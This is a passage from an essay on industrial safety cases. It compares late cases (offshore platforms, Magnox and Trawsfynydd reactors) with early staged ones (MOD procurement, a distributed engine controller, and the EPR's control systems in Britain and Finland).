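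The firmest evidence is the list of changes that followed HSE's objections. The companies had submitted their safety cases without these changes, so the shock of Piper Alpha and their own commercial interests had evidently not been enough to prompt them. But the direct effect of the objections was fairly small. In the limited sample that HSE analysed, only about 10% of issue notes led to a tangible improvement, and the rest produced clarifications or more information. An HSE official told the Oil & Gas Journal that getting 219 safety cases accepted had involved 22 major engineering changes. Even at £8 million each, the top of HSE's range, these would have cost £176 million, far less than the companies spent on physical work.

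Any effect must therefore have come mostly earlier, while companies were preparing cases they knew specialists would read. HSE thought this indirect effect might be at least as great as the direct one, but admitted that it could not easily be measured. Some managers supported the idea, and one said that the regulations had forced his company "to go back to first principles". Others complained about paperwork and excessive faith in risk figures. Most managers thought that changes in attitudes and management had mattered more than new hardware, which is plausible but even harder to verify.

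Nearly a quarter of the 1,102 offshore workers who returned a questionnaire thought a safety case was an instruction from HSE to carry out improvements. This was legally incorrect, but it was close to what they saw happening around them.

The offshore figures give only limited support to the idea that starting early is what matters. The newest of the thirteen installations began production in 1993, so its designers had probably worked after Piper Alpha, while the government was developing the regulations. The planned measures still reduced its risk by 60%. HSE also required safety cases for new designs and had received thirteen by March 1995, but some came too late for its comments to have much effect on the project. HSE saw a difficulty beyond bad planning. Assessors want detail that emerges only as the design develops, so a detailed case is almost bound to be late. The 2005 regulations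 that replaced the original ones required the operator of a new production installation to notify HSE at the early design stage and submit the safety case later.

But starting late limited what the safety cases could achieve. The three old platforms would still be riskier than the newest one after the work was complete. None of the nineteen companies surveyed reported spending anything on relocating risers, the pipes that bring oil and gas up from the seabed, although the survey had a category for it. Perhaps no riser needed moving, or valves were cheaper, but a designer could have chosen a better position at little cost.

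### Old reactors and modern standards

The second group of late cases covers the Magnox reactors, Britain's first generation of nuclear power stations. It is useful because it did not follow a disaster at a British power station. The reactors, named after the magnesium alloy around their fuel, started up between 1956 and 1971. Their owners had assumed a life of 20 to 25 years when working out whether the reactors would pay. In the late 1970s the owners told the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, the part of HSE that licensed reactors, that they wanted to run them for longer. The Inspectorate would agree only if each station underwent a "long-term safety review".

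The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate's *Report by HM NII on the results of Magnox LTSRs and PSRs*, published in 2000, sets out what each owner had to do:

1. confirm that the plant was safe enough to continue operating;
2. find anything, such as ageing, that might limit its safe life;
3. compare it with modern standards and make any reasonably practicable improvements.

The first task alone would have encouraged the owner to justify the plant, but the other two required the owner to look for problems. An old reactor did not have to meet every modern standard, but where it fell short, the owner had to explain why meeting the standard would be unreasonable. The Inspectorate took the plant's age into account when judging what was reasonable.

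The first two reviews, of Berkeley and Bradwell, revealed twelve problems that probably affected most of the other stations. The Inspectorate and the owners agreed to tackle these at every station without waiting for the remaining reviews, and by 1994 the work had cost about £100 million. The design changes to these reactors, which had been running for decades, included a second shutdown method that did not depend on the control rods, an extra supply of cooling water for use after a shutdown, and emergency centres in case the main control room became uninhabitable.

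The reviews also led to the discovery of previously unknown hazards. At Sizewell A, follow-up work included ultrasonic or similar inspection through the thickness of the boiler welds. HSE's *United Kingdom's National Report on Compliance with the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1998) says the inspectors found significant defects in three of the boilers on the second reactor. The owner had shut the reactor down for routine maintenance at the end of 1995, and the Inspectorate did not allow it to restart until March 1999, after the owner had repaired the welds.

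This is much stronger evidence than the offshore risk figures because we can trace the steps from the review to the inspection, the defects and the repair. No other explanation seems necessary.

The closures of Berkeley and Hunterston A are harder to interpret. The Inspectorate wanted a satisfactory plan for modifications and inspections at Berkeley by March 1989, and the owner closed the station on the last day of that month. At Hunterston A, the Inspectorate would allow operation beyond March 1990 only if the owner had fully resolved the Inspectorate's main requirements, and the owner announced that the station would stop by then. The Inspectorate says that both owners closed their stations for economic reasons and, in Berkeley's case, explicitly not for safety reasons. The timing suggests that the cost of the outstanding work was one of the economic reasons, but the Inspectorate's account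 does not show how much it mattered.

### Trawsfynydd

Trawsfynydd, a nuclear power station in Snowdonia, had been generating since 1965. The unusual design of its two reactors exposed their steel pressure vessels to more than twice as many neutrons as the vessels at any other Magnox station. Neutrons gradually make steel brittle, so a cracked vessel that would once have stretched may break suddenly. Each vessel contained a radioactive core and hot gas under pressure, and the station had no containment building to hold anything that escaped.

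The owner, Nuclear Electric, shut both reactors down in February 1991. According to Hansard (1991), the company had new data about the effect of radiation on the steel and wanted to run the reactors at a lower gas pressure. The Inspectorate supported the decision and said the reactors would not restart without its agreement. Hansard (1991) records that Nuclear Electric then reviewed its four other Magnox stations with steel vessels, and that the Inspectorate let those stations continue after changes to how they were run.

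The long-term safety review was the main basis for judging whether Trawsfynydd could continue operating, as a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1992), and the Inspectorate would not accept the review without a better safety case for the vessels. We don't know whether the review had prompted the new data.

Nuclear Electric cited the cautious design of the vessels, the pressure test at the start of their life, inspection results, and the chance of detecting a leak before a break. It also proposed operating conditions that would keep the steel warm enough to remain ductile. HSE explains that the Inspectorate rejected the safety case mainly because Nuclear Electric had inferred the properties of the vessels from relatively few tests of irradiated steel, and the other arguments did not make up for this weakness.

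The inspectors accepted that a crack was very unlikely, but they thought the consequences would be so serious that they needed more evidence before a restart (Wilkie, 1993, *Safety fears lead to nuclear plant closure*, the Independent). At the corresponding point in the Nimrod's safety case, the project team rated a fire "improbable" and proceeded without seeking more evidence.

The missing tests would have required irradiating steel samples in other reactors, which would have taken a long time and many staff. Nuclear Electric had already spent £6 million to £7 million on modifications, and estimated that it had lost about £100 million in electricity production. On 20 July 1993 it announced that Trawsfynydd would not reopen. John Collier, its chairman, said that the modifications would have reduced output and that the station would have struggled to cover its costs over its remaining life.

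The Independent called this the first closure of a British nuclear power station on safety grounds, while the company gave economic reasons. I think both accounts can be true, because the Inspectorate decided how much evidence was enough and the company decided that getting it wasn't worth the money. If the reactors had been ten years old, the company might have paid for the tests. Wilkie also reports that the station would almost certainly have failed its review in 1995 anyway. The Inspectorate, however, found that only the pressure vessels would have prevented the reactors from returning to service.

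Lateness mattered at Trawsfynydd because evidence was scarce, not because anyone had forgotten how the vessels worked. The Inspectorate wanted measurements of steel after decades of radiation, and there were too few of them. Engineers writing a safety case before construction could have predicted this need and planned to collect more measurements, perhaps by putting extra samples in the vessels from the start. By 1993 the company could obtain them only slowly and at great expense. Starting late made it harder to show that the plant was safe, and the plant closed because the burden of proof was on the company.

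### What the power to refuse could and couldn't do

By the end of March 1995 HSE had accepted 89 offshore safety cases, and no dispute had ended in a formal refusal. Companies had every reason to settle before the deadline, and the owner of the withdrawn drilling rig avoided a refusal by leaving, so the lack of refusals does not prove that HSE would have accepted any case. At Trawsfynydd too, the Inspectorate only had to withhold its agreement. This was easier because the reactors were already shut, and closing a station that was supplying electricity would have taken more resolve.

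The power would have been of little use without people who could tell a weak argument from a strong one. The regulators' instruction to companies to look for improvements also seems to have mattered. After Piper Alpha, few people would have assumed that an old platform was safe, so the offshore cases alone can't separate the effect of the regulations from that of the disaster. The Magnox reviews make the regulator's role look more important, because the Inspectorate had agreed the reviews' objectives by January 1984, even though there had been no recent accident at a British power station.

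Even a careful regulator can approve a safety case on too little evidence. The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate cleared Hinkley Point A to keep operating in 1991 and again in 1995, although it had noted that the weld metal in the pressure vessels needed special attention. In December 1999 new doubts about the properties of the vessels undermined the safety case, and the reactors stayed shut. The Inspectorate wanted more assurance than the owner's revised case provided, and in May 2000 the owner closed the station for what it called business reasons. The earlier approvals had depended on continued monitoring, so the system partly worked as intended, but two full reviews had evidently not settled whether the vessels were safe to operate.

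The regulator also lost leverage by accepting promises of future work. The Inspectorate generally let reactors run while their owners completed the improvements, many of which took longer than planned. Earthquake protection was one of the twelve common problems identified in the 1980s, and work on it was still incomplete at several stations in 2000. The Inspectorate gave technical reasons for the delay and was satisfied that the stations remained safe. But an owner who already has permission to run for another ten years has less reason to hurry. For future reviews, the Inspectorate proposed that owners should complete all significant improvements by the date of its decision, which meant starting at least three years beforehand.

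## Preliminary, interim and operational cases in aerospace and defence

The MOD's 1996 safety standard called for starting a safety case as early as possible, so that engineers deal with hazards "while the opportunities for their exclusion exist". A designer who sees early enough that a reactor needs a second shutdown method only has to change a drawing, whereas the owners of the Magnox reactors had to add one to power stations that had been running for decades. In *Building a Preliminary Safety Case*, Kelly, Bate and colleagues quote the standard and then work through their own early safety case for a new kind of aircraft engine controller.

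### An engine controller without any test results

An engine controller is a computer that uses sensor readings to set, for example, how much fuel an engine receives. Conventional controllers have one central processor, with separate cables to all the sensors and actuators (devices that move parts such as valves). The York team, with funding from Rolls-Royce, was working on a distributed controller, in which several processors would share the work and exchange messages with "smart" sensors and actuators over a databus, a shared cable. This could save weight and money and make it easy to add processors. But the approach was new, and aerospace certifiers examine new ideas especially closely. A company could spend years building such a controller and then find that it could not argue convincingly that the controller was safe.

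In the proposed design, three processors do the same calculation and a device called a voter compares their answers. The voter resets a processor whose answer differs from the other two, and stops using it if it needs several resets in quick succession. With only two processors, the voter could detect a difference but not identify which answer was wrong. A separate timer, the watchdog, detects when a processor takes too long.

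The industry already knew the main hazards of aircraft engines, such as a thrust reverser (which helps slow an aircraft after landing) deploying in flight. The team asked which controller failures could cause them. Parts can break at random, and the controller can produce a correct answer too late or a wrong answer. How long a wrong answer lasts may also matter. An engine takes time to heat up, so a momentary error in the fuel demand is unlikely to do harm, but a lasting one could overheat the engine. Even a momentary command to deploy the thrust reverser in flight can be catastrophic, as the loss of a Lauda Air Boeing 767 showed.

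The team set out its argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram notation that shows how safety claims are broken down and which evidence supports them. The top claim is that the architecture provides an acceptably safe platform for engine control, and a symbol beside it shows that the customer decides what counts as acceptable. Two claims support the top claim: that the risk of an intolerable failure is low enough, and that the finished platform has all the safety properties it needs.

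The claim about risk starts from a risk budget, which allows engine failures to cause the loss of an aircraft about once in 100,000 flight hours. The team allots a tenth of that to the control system, which may therefore fail once in a million hours. Testing alone could not establish such a low rate, because engineers would need about three million hours without a failure to be 95% confident of it, and a single controller would take more than 340 years to run that long. They have to rely largely on analysis, so they need a design whose behaviour they can analyse. It is much easier to choose such a design at the beginning than to change another design later to make it analysable.

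The part of the argument about timing shows how this works. In words, it looks like this:

- Claim: the platform's timing is correct, meaning that the engine stays within its defined performance and environmental conditions.
  - Claim: the timing requirements are the right ones.
    - They come from a common set of requirements that similar engines have used safely for more than ten million hours.
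    - The engine behaves correctly in simulation.
    - The engine behaves correctly in trials.
  - Claim: the platform meets the timing requirements.
    - The rule that decides which task runs next is deterministic, so engineers can work out in advance what the processor will do.
    - Static timing analysis, which calculates the timing without running the system, guarantees that every task finishes in time.

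At this stage, every branch of the team's argument ends in a claim that the team has yet to support. GSN has a symbol for these "undeveloped" claims. For random failures, the team promises a fault tree (a diagram of the combinations of faults that could cause a catastrophic failure) and tables showing how each component can fail. For design errors, it promises to follow the procedures that the civil software standard sets for systems whose failure would be catastrophic.

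### What the argument required of the design

Kelly and colleagues treat the undeveloped claims as criteria for judging any proposed architecture. Designers could meet the reliability claim with either one extremely reliable component or several ordinary ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a processor fails once in 10,000 hours and that the controller needs two working processors out of three. On a ten-hour flight, each processor has a 0.1% chance of failing, and the chance that at least two fail is about three in a million. This is roughly one failure in 3.3 million flight hours, well within the budget. A single processor would have to be a hundred times more reliable to meet the budget.

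The calculation assumes that the processors fail independently, which is one reason each has its own memory. It also leaves out design errors. Three copies of the same faulty program will give the same wrong answer, and the voter will accept it. The argument therefore needs its separate claim about how the engineers develop the system.

The timing branch led the team to choose fixed-priority scheduling in which a task, once started, runs without interruption, because engineers can calculate the timing of such a schedule. The fault branch required the platform to recover within a set time, since another fault is more dangerous while a processor is out of action. A designer thinking only about how to run an engine might never have written down that requirement.

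Engineers find it hard to predict how much processing power, memory and databus capacity a controller will eventually need, and a controller that runs out could respond late or wrongly. Wrong predictions had often led to rework on earlier projects. The team therefore required an architecture to which engineers could easily add further subsystems. If the team had considered this uncertainty only at the end of the project, it would have been a gap in the safety case's evidence.

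But the safety argument did not determine every design decision. The design has only two databuses, for commercial reasons related to cable weight. The team argues that the chosen type of databus tolerates many faults by itself, and assumes that at most one databus will shut down during a flight. That may be sound, but the engineers were defending a decision made on other grounds, which is the fault critics find in late safety cases. Some of the undeveloped claims also mention the voter and the watchdog, so they are hardly neutral criteria for "any" architecture.

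Because the team developed the argument and the architecture in parallel, we often can't tell which came first. The team doesn't describe any design it rejected because of the argument, and it bases its claim that early arguments reduce rework on its own experience. The example covers only the platform, so it leaves out errors in the engine control program that would run on it. It shows that engineers can write a specific and demanding safety argument before they have a detailed design, but not whether the finished controller was safer as a result.

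### The stages of a defence purchase

The York example covers one early issue of a safety case. The MOD's procedure gives the purpose of the main reports on a large military project. The table shows which decisions each report can still affect, and its last column lists who outside the project team has a "red card", the MOD's term for the power to stop an activity on safety grounds.

| Stage | What the report has to show | What it can still change | Who holds a red card |
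|---|---|---|---|
| Concept (Outline Business Case) | The team understands the potential risks and has a strategy for controlling them | What the forces ask for, and which kinds of solution to consider | Nobody |
| Main investment decision (Full Business Case) | How the options compare, and that the team can control the risks of the chosen one | Which option to buy | Nobody |
| Trials | The planned trials are safe enough | Whether and how the trials go ahead, and the design if there is time | The trials authorities |
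| Before production | Manufacturing has not made the design less safe | Production methods and, at a higher price, the design | Nobody listed |
| Acceptance | The system meets its safety requirements | Whether the customer takes it | The customer |
| Introduction to service | The whole system is safe within defined limits, with support in place | Limits on use, training, maintenance, and whether it enters service at all | Release-to-service authorities or the nuclear regulator, and some naval authorities |

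Suppose the army needs to get convoys across minefields. At the concept stage there is little technical information, so the team estimates risks from what the system must do. It might notice that the draft requirement assumes a crew, although the army only needs a clear path. At the main investment decision, it might compare crewed and remotely controlled vehicles and recommend a remotely controlled one. If the MOD buys a crewed vehicle anyway, the designers can still thicken its floor. Just before the vehicle enters service, the remaining options are mostly speed limits, training and refusing to accept it.

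The MOD wants each project to start a common safety case at the concept stage and develop from it a separate case for each option under consideration. If the team finds that an option can't be made tolerably safe, it closes that option's case and keeps it for reference. Nothing has been built at that point, so few people would call the case a justification of what exists.

The MOD also wants the project to consider disposal at the start, before hazardous features enter the design, even though that may be thirty years before the system is scrapped. If designers use a toxic material or store energy in a part that nobody can later disarm, the people who scrap the system will have to deal with the hazard.

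The reports are issued at formal points, but the work behind them should be continuous. According to the MOD's *Project-Oriented Safety Management System Manual* (2007), major design changes can happen at any time until the design freeze, and they may change which accidents are possible. A team that updated its safety case only at the main milestones could spend months analysing a design that its colleagues had abandoned.

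At the first two stages, where the safety case can change most, nobody outside the project holds a red card, meaning the power to refuse. The MOD's *Safety Cases During the Project Life Cycle* (2011), which uses the stages' former names, Initial Gate and Main Gate, puts "None" in the relevant column of its table for both. The officials who scrutinise the business case can presumably refuse the money, but they see only a short summary of the safety case report. The trials authorities, the customer and the release authorities can refuse later, when refusing costs more. The offshore and nuclear regulators also got their power over old equipment late, but they read the whole case.

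The project team must consult possible regulators early, as experts, and take account of independent safety assessors and auditors if it has appointed them. Advice can work well if the team wants it. Under the 2024 edition of the staged procedure, anyone who rejects specialist advice must justify the decision with evidence, and if specialists keep raising the same safety concern, a more senior person must endorse the rejection. An open entry like H73 in the Nimrod's hazard log would have been harder to overlook under such a rule, if a specialist had raised it.

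### Equipment that already exists

The same procedure has a rule for retrospective application, which covers equipment already in service without a safety case and equipment not yet in use whose design the MOD has accepted. Both require the MOD's safety appraisal, which results in a safety case report. The appraisal must include any shortfalls in the existing precautions and recommendations for sustaining the required level of safety.

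The amount of work this involves depends on the equipment's age, condition, hazards and remaining service life, and on how hard it is to show that the risks are ALARP. Taking remaining service life into account is sensible if the planned retirement date is realistic, but the Nimrod's was not.

Unlike the rule for new projects, the retrospective rule does not require a comparison of options. It also does not require a comparison with modern standards, which produced much of the useful work on the Magnox reactors. Appraisers may still recommend a redesign, because the general duty to reduce risk also applies to old equipment, but the rule encourages them to check the existing arrangements.

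The MOD has also kept its reassurance that most of the hazards should already be known. That sentence was in the 2007 edition, a year after XV230 exploded, and is still in the 2024 edition, fifteen years after the Nimrod Review. It is odd to tell people what they will probably find just before asking them to look, though the next sentence partly makes up for this by requiring the safety case to record the hazards whether or not the assumption holds.

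Other parts of the 2024 edition deal with age better. The MOD now says that what matters, whatever the equipment's age, is how well people know its condition and how its use has changed. It calls for a review of the safety case when equipment takes on a new role, stays in use beyond its design life, or its owner contracts out safety management. Several of these conditions would have applied to the Nimrod.

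### Equipment needed within months

An urgent operational requirement is a need that arises from a current or imminent operation and that ordinary procurement would meet too late. *Urgent Operational Requirements* (Cant and Mahony, 2011) cites a British official who said in 2009 that the MOD had recently responded to about 1,600 such requirements. This produced 700 new items of equipment, often in less than six months, including armoured patrol vehicles for Iraq and Afghanistan. Where possible, the MOD modified equipment already on the market.

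Engineers quickly fitted the Nimrod with in-flight refuelling equipment during the Falklands War of 1982, when the RAF urgently needed the aircraft to stay up for as long as 20 hours. Pipes in the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay that had not been used in flight now carried fuel past the hot duct. In 1989 engineers revised the installation to meet the normal design standard, and it became a permanent part of the aircraft. The emergency was over by then, and somebody could have done the analysis that the war had left no time for.

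Urgent projects may skip the first two stages. For munitions, the MOD's 2007 procedure allowed special arrangements for projects that did not have to pass Initial Gate and Main Gate, but an independent review panel still had to endorse the safety case report before the forces accepted the weapon. These projects could omit the early reports, which could have changed the choice of equipment. Their safety cases were then completed after the weapon had been chosen, and perhaps after a manufacturer had designed it for another customer. In that respect, equipment bought urgently resembles equipment with a retrospective safety case begun before first use.

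Restrictions can partly compensate for missing evidence. When an urgent requirement exposes people to a munition before the full risk assessment is complete, the MOD's internal regulator, the Defence Safety Authority or DSA (2019), allows the assessment to cover a limited set of environments. A weapon assessed only for dry heat might then go to a desert but not to a ship. Restrictions are also useful for equipment that has been in service for years. The MOD's *JSP 815 Element 7 Equipment design manufacture and maintenance* (2024) suggests limiting operations when maintenance, training or crew numbers fall short, until the problem is fixed.

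A restriction can create problems of its own. Imagine that a heavily armoured vehicle reaches the front before anyone has tested it on steep slopes, and that the army confines it to roads until the tests are complete. The MOD lists four things to consider before relying on a caveat like this:

1. how the people who need to know will hear about it;
2. how anyone will enforce it;
3. whether it adds hazards or makes known ones worse;
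4. whether it could interact with other restrictions and make the system less safe.

The third would matter most here, because an enemy who knows that the vehicles stay on the roads can tell where to bury bombs. The MOD adds that teams should not rush this decision to meet a milestone and should plan how the restriction will end. Without a plan, a temporary limit could last for years, or soldiers could start to ignore it.

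### What urgency can't excuse

Cant and Mahony, who worked for Australia's defence research organisation, conclude that an urgent project can leave out almost no part of a safety case. They have a good argument for treating safety differently from other project risks. An urgent deadline tends to limit overspending, because the project is short. It often makes sense to accept some risk of technical failure, because taking too long to prevent a failure would also leave the forces without the equipment. But a deadline does not limit how many people the equipment might kill. Commanders can reasonably accept some danger to avoid a greater one, but they need to know how much danger they are accepting.

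Cant and Mahony therefore say that no project, however urgent, should omit the hazard analysis. They describe the analysis as a systematic thought experiment by a diverse group of knowledgeable people, and think it takes less work than many expect. The group lists the accidents the system could cause, how severe they would be, and what in the surroundings might prevent them. If the group then assumes the worst about the equipment's reliability, it has an upper limit on the risk. An acceptance authority could decide that even this worst case is better than sending troops without the equipment.

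They doubt, though, that a hazard list alone would satisfy the law. Australian law required the equipment's suppliers to take reasonably practicable steps to prevent harm, and a list hardly shows that they took any. An Australian safety case therefore also includes an argument that the system is safe when everything works, and another that it stays safe when parts fail. Cant and Mahony reject dropping either argument, because protection against failures is of little use if the system is dangerous when everything works, and the system's risk can't be determined without considering failures.

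They do accept that urgency might justify less rigorous evidence, if the safety case is explicit about this and the people accepting the system agree. Otherwise they want roughly the same body of evidence in less time, which means assigning more safety engineers. They concede that their conclusion is "perhaps unsurprising", because they are measuring urgent projects against the Australian standard whose approach they favour. This advice is of little use to a project that has neither the time nor the engineers. Their advice about hazard analysis is more practical, since a group can do a useful version in days.

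Reuse can save much more time than omission. Cant and Mahony divide urgent projects according to how much of an existing safety case still applies:

- **New equipment.** A flak jacket made of an unfamiliar material may need only a short safety case, because the jacket is simple and the main questions are about toxicity, heat and fit. A complex new system is unlikely to be ready in time at all.
- **A modification.** If the army fits a better lamp to an armoured vehicle, most of the old safety case should still hold, though someone has to check that the lamp itself isn't dangerous.
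- **A new setting.** Moving existing equipment can look easy but undermine the whole argument. Their example is a shipboard system that points radar and laser beams at incoming missiles. The beams could hurt friendly forces, so the ship defines areas where the system must not aim them. On land, where people and vehicles move about in less predictable ways, nobody may be able to define such areas.

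The modification that added refuelling equipment to the Nimrod also changed how the aircraft operated. Reusing the old assurance for the dry bay would have meant relying on an analysis done when its pipes carried no fuel in flight.

Cant and Mahony report that some systems bought urgently did not enter service because the safety risk was too high. They name none of these systems, so we can't tell whether the safety case revealed the problem or merely recorded it. But the refusals suggest that even a hurried, late safety case need not end in approval. In Australia, only the government, the chief of the defence force and the heads of the services could accept the risks from skipping the normal process, so a project manager facing a deadline could not accept them.

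### Objections to writing the case early

Critics of staged cases can point out that a preliminary safety case consists largely of assumptions. The MOD admits that early cases are likely to depend on several assumptions, and that the strength of a case depends on how realistic they are. For example, the engine controller's timing requirements came from engines that presumably had conventional controllers, and the team assumed that the same requirements would suit a distributed one. Kelly (2011), in *Introduction to Safety Cases*, calls an argument without evidence "unfounded", and by that test most preliminary cases are unfounded.

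That would be a serious defect if anyone used a preliminary case to justify flying an aircraft, but the case only has to support a decision to continue designing. The York team planned to check its assumption about timing first in simulation and then in extensive engine trials. The MOD suggests keeping assumptions in a separate list, so that people with direct knowledge can challenge them well before the report is due. Otherwise, an assumption may go unchecked for so long that people take it for a finding. This can happen in a late case too, as it did with the Nimrod team's assumption that a fire was "improbable", but in a staged case people have more years to get used to an assumption.

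The objection that the stages can become formalities is harder to answer. An early report supports a funding decision, the people making the decision read a summary, and nobody outside the project can stop it on safety grounds. The team therefore has a strong incentive to write a reassuring report. The standard reply is that neglecting safety early will cause trouble later, and the MOD warns of delays, unexpected costs and newly discovered requirements that keep a system out of service. This warning will worry a team less if its members will have moved on by then, or if they expect the MOD to accept an expensive system with restrictions. Auditors of military aircraft did find that new purchases often entered service with restrictions on their use. Giving an outside body the power to stop a project at the main investment decision would address the problem more directly.

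The third objection is that a team which wrote the argument early may defend it. By the time trials start, the engineers may have spent years explaining why the design is safe, so an unwelcome result threatens their argument as well as their schedule. GSN may make this worse. Cant and Mahony recount Haddon-Cave's warning that people using the notation could assume the system is safe, or look for supporting evidence when they should be analysing the risk. A GSN diagram does start from the claim that the system is acceptably safe, and seeing empty places in it can tempt people to fill them.

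The undeveloped claims offer some protection because they commit the team in advance to tests that the design could fail. If the static timing analysis shows that a task can finish late, the engineers can't easily deny that they promised to check. They could still weaken the claim, so someone needs to compare each version of the safety case with the previous one. Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, argue that engineers must assess how every design change and every new piece of evidence affects the original argument. They also report that many safety engineers found this difficult.

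The MOD says that people should try to refute the safety case throughout the system's life. If they succeed, the owner may have to gather more evidence, make changes or withdraw the system. This is a good rule, but people are rarely the best at refuting their own arguments. The Australian standard gives the job to an independent evaluator, who judges whether the system itself is safe as well as whether the team followed the process. Cant and Mahony give the example of an explosive round whose makers claim that no safety issues remain once the gun has fired it. The paperwork might comply with the standard, but an evaluator would reject the hazard analysis because nobody had considered the round landing in the wrong place. An evaluator could still spot the omission just before service, but with the preliminary case they could raise it before anyone had designed the fuse.

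## The EPR: one reactor design assessed before and during construction

The French company AREVA designed the EPR, a large pressurised water reactor, and in 2009 it was trying to satisfy nuclear regulators in Britain, Finland and France. All three objected to the links between the systems that run the reactor and the systems that protect it. No EPR was under construction in Britain, but the journalist Gatermann (2009) reported that Olkiluoto 3 in Finland had been under construction since August 2005. Flamanville 3 in France was also partly built. This was, by accident, close to the kind of controlled comparison that Habli and colleagues thought unlikely.

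### Why protection must not fail along with control

A reactor's control and instrumentation equipment measures temperatures and pressures and uses the readings to operate pumps and valves. Control systems do this during normal running. Protection systems act when the plant leaves its normal limits, for instance by shutting the reactor down. A faulty control system can push the plant outside those limits, so the same fault must not also disable the protection system, as it could if the two shared a power supply.

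The EPR had seven systems that were supposed to be independent, but they ran on only two families of computer equipment, or "platforms", according to *Contrôle-commande de l'EPR* (2010) by IRSN, the French regulator's technical adviser. AREVA had developed one platform, Teleperm XS, for nuclear protection. The other, SPPA-T2000, was a general industrial product from Siemens that handled normal operation but also some protection functions. Computer networks connected much of the equipment. A fault in one platform could therefore disable several defences at once.

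Britain's HSE also objected to the reliability figures. In a 2009 letter to the companies, *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture*, the inspectors noted that the safety case assumed AREVA's platform would fail once in every 100,000 times it was called upon, and Siemens's once in every 10,000. Multiplying the two gives one failure in a billion for the pair, but this is valid only if the platforms fail independently. If, to use an invented figure, a shared fault disabled both once in every 100,000 times they were called upon, the pair would fail at least 10,000 times as often as the case claims.

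Even if the two systems shared no faults, the figures were ambitious. The normal limit for claims about a single computer-based system was one failure in 10,000. At the Sizewell B power station, the claim had been one in ten million for a computer system combined with a system built from simpler hardware. The EPR's designers wanted a figure a hundred times better than that from two computer systems.

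HSE also had "serious reservations" about letting less important systems send instructions to the protection system. The instructions included vetoes and resets, so a fault in equipment built to a lower standard might stop the protection system from acting. In Britain, information normally flows only outwards from a protection system.

### What the British assessment could still change

HSE was examining the EPR through generic design assessment, in which inspectors judge a reactor design before anyone has a licence to build it on a particular site. AREVA and the French electricity company EDF had submitted the design jointly. The second step dealt mainly with the concept, the third with whole systems and the arguments for them, and the fourth with the details. If inspectors found a serious problem, they could raise a "regulatory issue", which might prevent acceptance. They could also accept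 everything except the control systems and leave those to a separate licensing process. World Nuclear News' *Long hard road to new build* mentions this option for the EPR.

The wider British system has a sequence of safety reports. HSE's nuclear inspectors later became the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), and ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) sets out a typical sequence for a complex plant, though companies may combine or skip stages:

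1. The preliminary safety report belongs to early design. The company explains which options it considered and why it chose one of them, and it can still choose another.
2. The pre-construction safety report comes just before "a paper design starts to become physical reality". It describes how the main systems fit together and how reliable they must be. Engineers can still rearrange whole systems on paper, but they would normally freeze the design at this point.
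3. Pre-operational reports deal with the plant as built, often first without nuclear material and then with it. The owner can still change procedures or hold back the fuel, but changing equipment now means taking something out.
4. The operational safety case supports the running plant. The owner can tighten limits and maintenance, or modify the plant, as the Magnox owners did.

Companies can carry an unresolved question from one report to the next, but ONR warns that doing so increasingly risks a later refusal. Early submissions let the regulator influence a project "before options are closed out". The nuclear inspectors can also withhold their acceptance, unlike the outsiders who see the early reports on a British defence project.

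ONR lists a common fault in which the company makes its decisions first and adds the ALARP argument afterwards. The British EPR was at risk of this fault. HSE's *Step 3 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* explains that the British EPR and Flamanville 3 had identical control architecture because EDF and AREVA asked HSE, during the third step, to assess the Flamanville 3 design. The British safety case therefore came before construction in Britain but after the design. Of the four premises in the argument against late cases, the comparison mainly tests the one about the cost of changes. It is a weaker test of the one about presumption, because AREVA had already committed to the design in all three countries.

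### Britain: a new system on paper

HSE discussed its concerns with the companies in January 2009 and raised the formal issue on 16 April. It asked for a full response by the end of August, but was willing to accept a conceptual solution with a commitment to work out the details during the fourth step. An owner halfway through installing the equipment would have needed a much more detailed solution.

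The companies couldn't solve the problem just by claiming lower reliability for the two platforms. They had tried less demanding figures in their own risk calculations, and HSE concluded from the results that more credible figures would push the estimated risk close to or beyond its limits. If the platforms were less reliable than the designers had assumed, the reactor needed something else to keep the risk within those limits.

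HSE suggested a backup protection system that did not use computers, and pointed out that Olkiluoto 3 had one. This comparison was relevant to the ALARP test because a company would find it hard to argue that a precaution is impracticable when its own design includes it in another country.

In reply, EDF and AREVA promised four main changes, which HSE describes:

- a non-computerised backup for use if both platforms fail completely;
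- one-way communication from the protection system to less important systems, with any exception justified individually;
- a route of the highest safety class for all signals between the protection system and the operators' safety panel;
- lower reliability claims, of one failure in 10,000 for AREVA's platform and one in 100 for Siemens's.

The backup would have automatic functions in four separate divisions, with any two able to trigger action, and operators could also use controls wired directly to the equipment. The companies claimed that it would fail no more than once in 1,000 times. If all three systems were independent, their figures would again multiply to one in a billion, but each claim is now much easier to believe. A system without software is also less likely to share a fault with the other two.

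None of this was due to a good safety case. HSE found that the companies' pre-construction report rarely pointed to the evidence for its claims, and HSE's technical contractor saw no significant improvement in the argument when the companies reissued the report in June 2009. The inspectors found the weaknesses, which fits Andrew Rae's experience of finished designs, but they found them while the British reactor existed only in documents.

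HSE closed the regulatory issue on the EPR in 2010. It said the companies had dealt with most of the key actions and the rest no longer justified a regulatory issue, according to Energia.gr's *UK nuclear body closes regulatory issue on EPR reactor*.

### Finland: a building waiting for its controls

The Finnish regulator, STUK, was dealing with the same design in a plant that was already partly built. Its director general, Jukka Laaksonen, complained to AREVA's chief executive in a December 2008 letter that later leaked. The Independent reported that he said he had first raised the matter that spring. Without a design that met basic safety principles, he wrote, "I see no possibility to approve these important systems for installation" (quoted in The Electricity Forum's *Safety concerns raised over EPRs*).

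By then the builders had been on site for more than three years. Gatermann describes a STUK official in 2009 pointing to a drawing on which about two-thirds of the reactor building was marked green for finished. But Laaksonen was refusing to approve the control systems for installation. They still existed only as designs, so AREVA could redesign them without tearing out a finished system.

World Nuclear News' *Stuk requests more details on EPR systems* reports that in 2010 STUK was satisfied with the proposed modifications but wanted a clearer account of how the systems would stay independent. It also says that AREVA was expected to add a non-digital backup to the Finnish plant, whereas HSE had written in 2009 as if the plant already had one. Both accounts may be right if the backup was planned but had not yet been added.

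STUK did not approve the overall architecture until April 2014, and even then it wanted further analysis of possible failures. The builders had tested the containment for pressure and leaks that February. STUK's annual report for 2014, *Regulatory oversight of nuclear safety in Finland*, still identifies the control systems as the most important open question about the plant's design.

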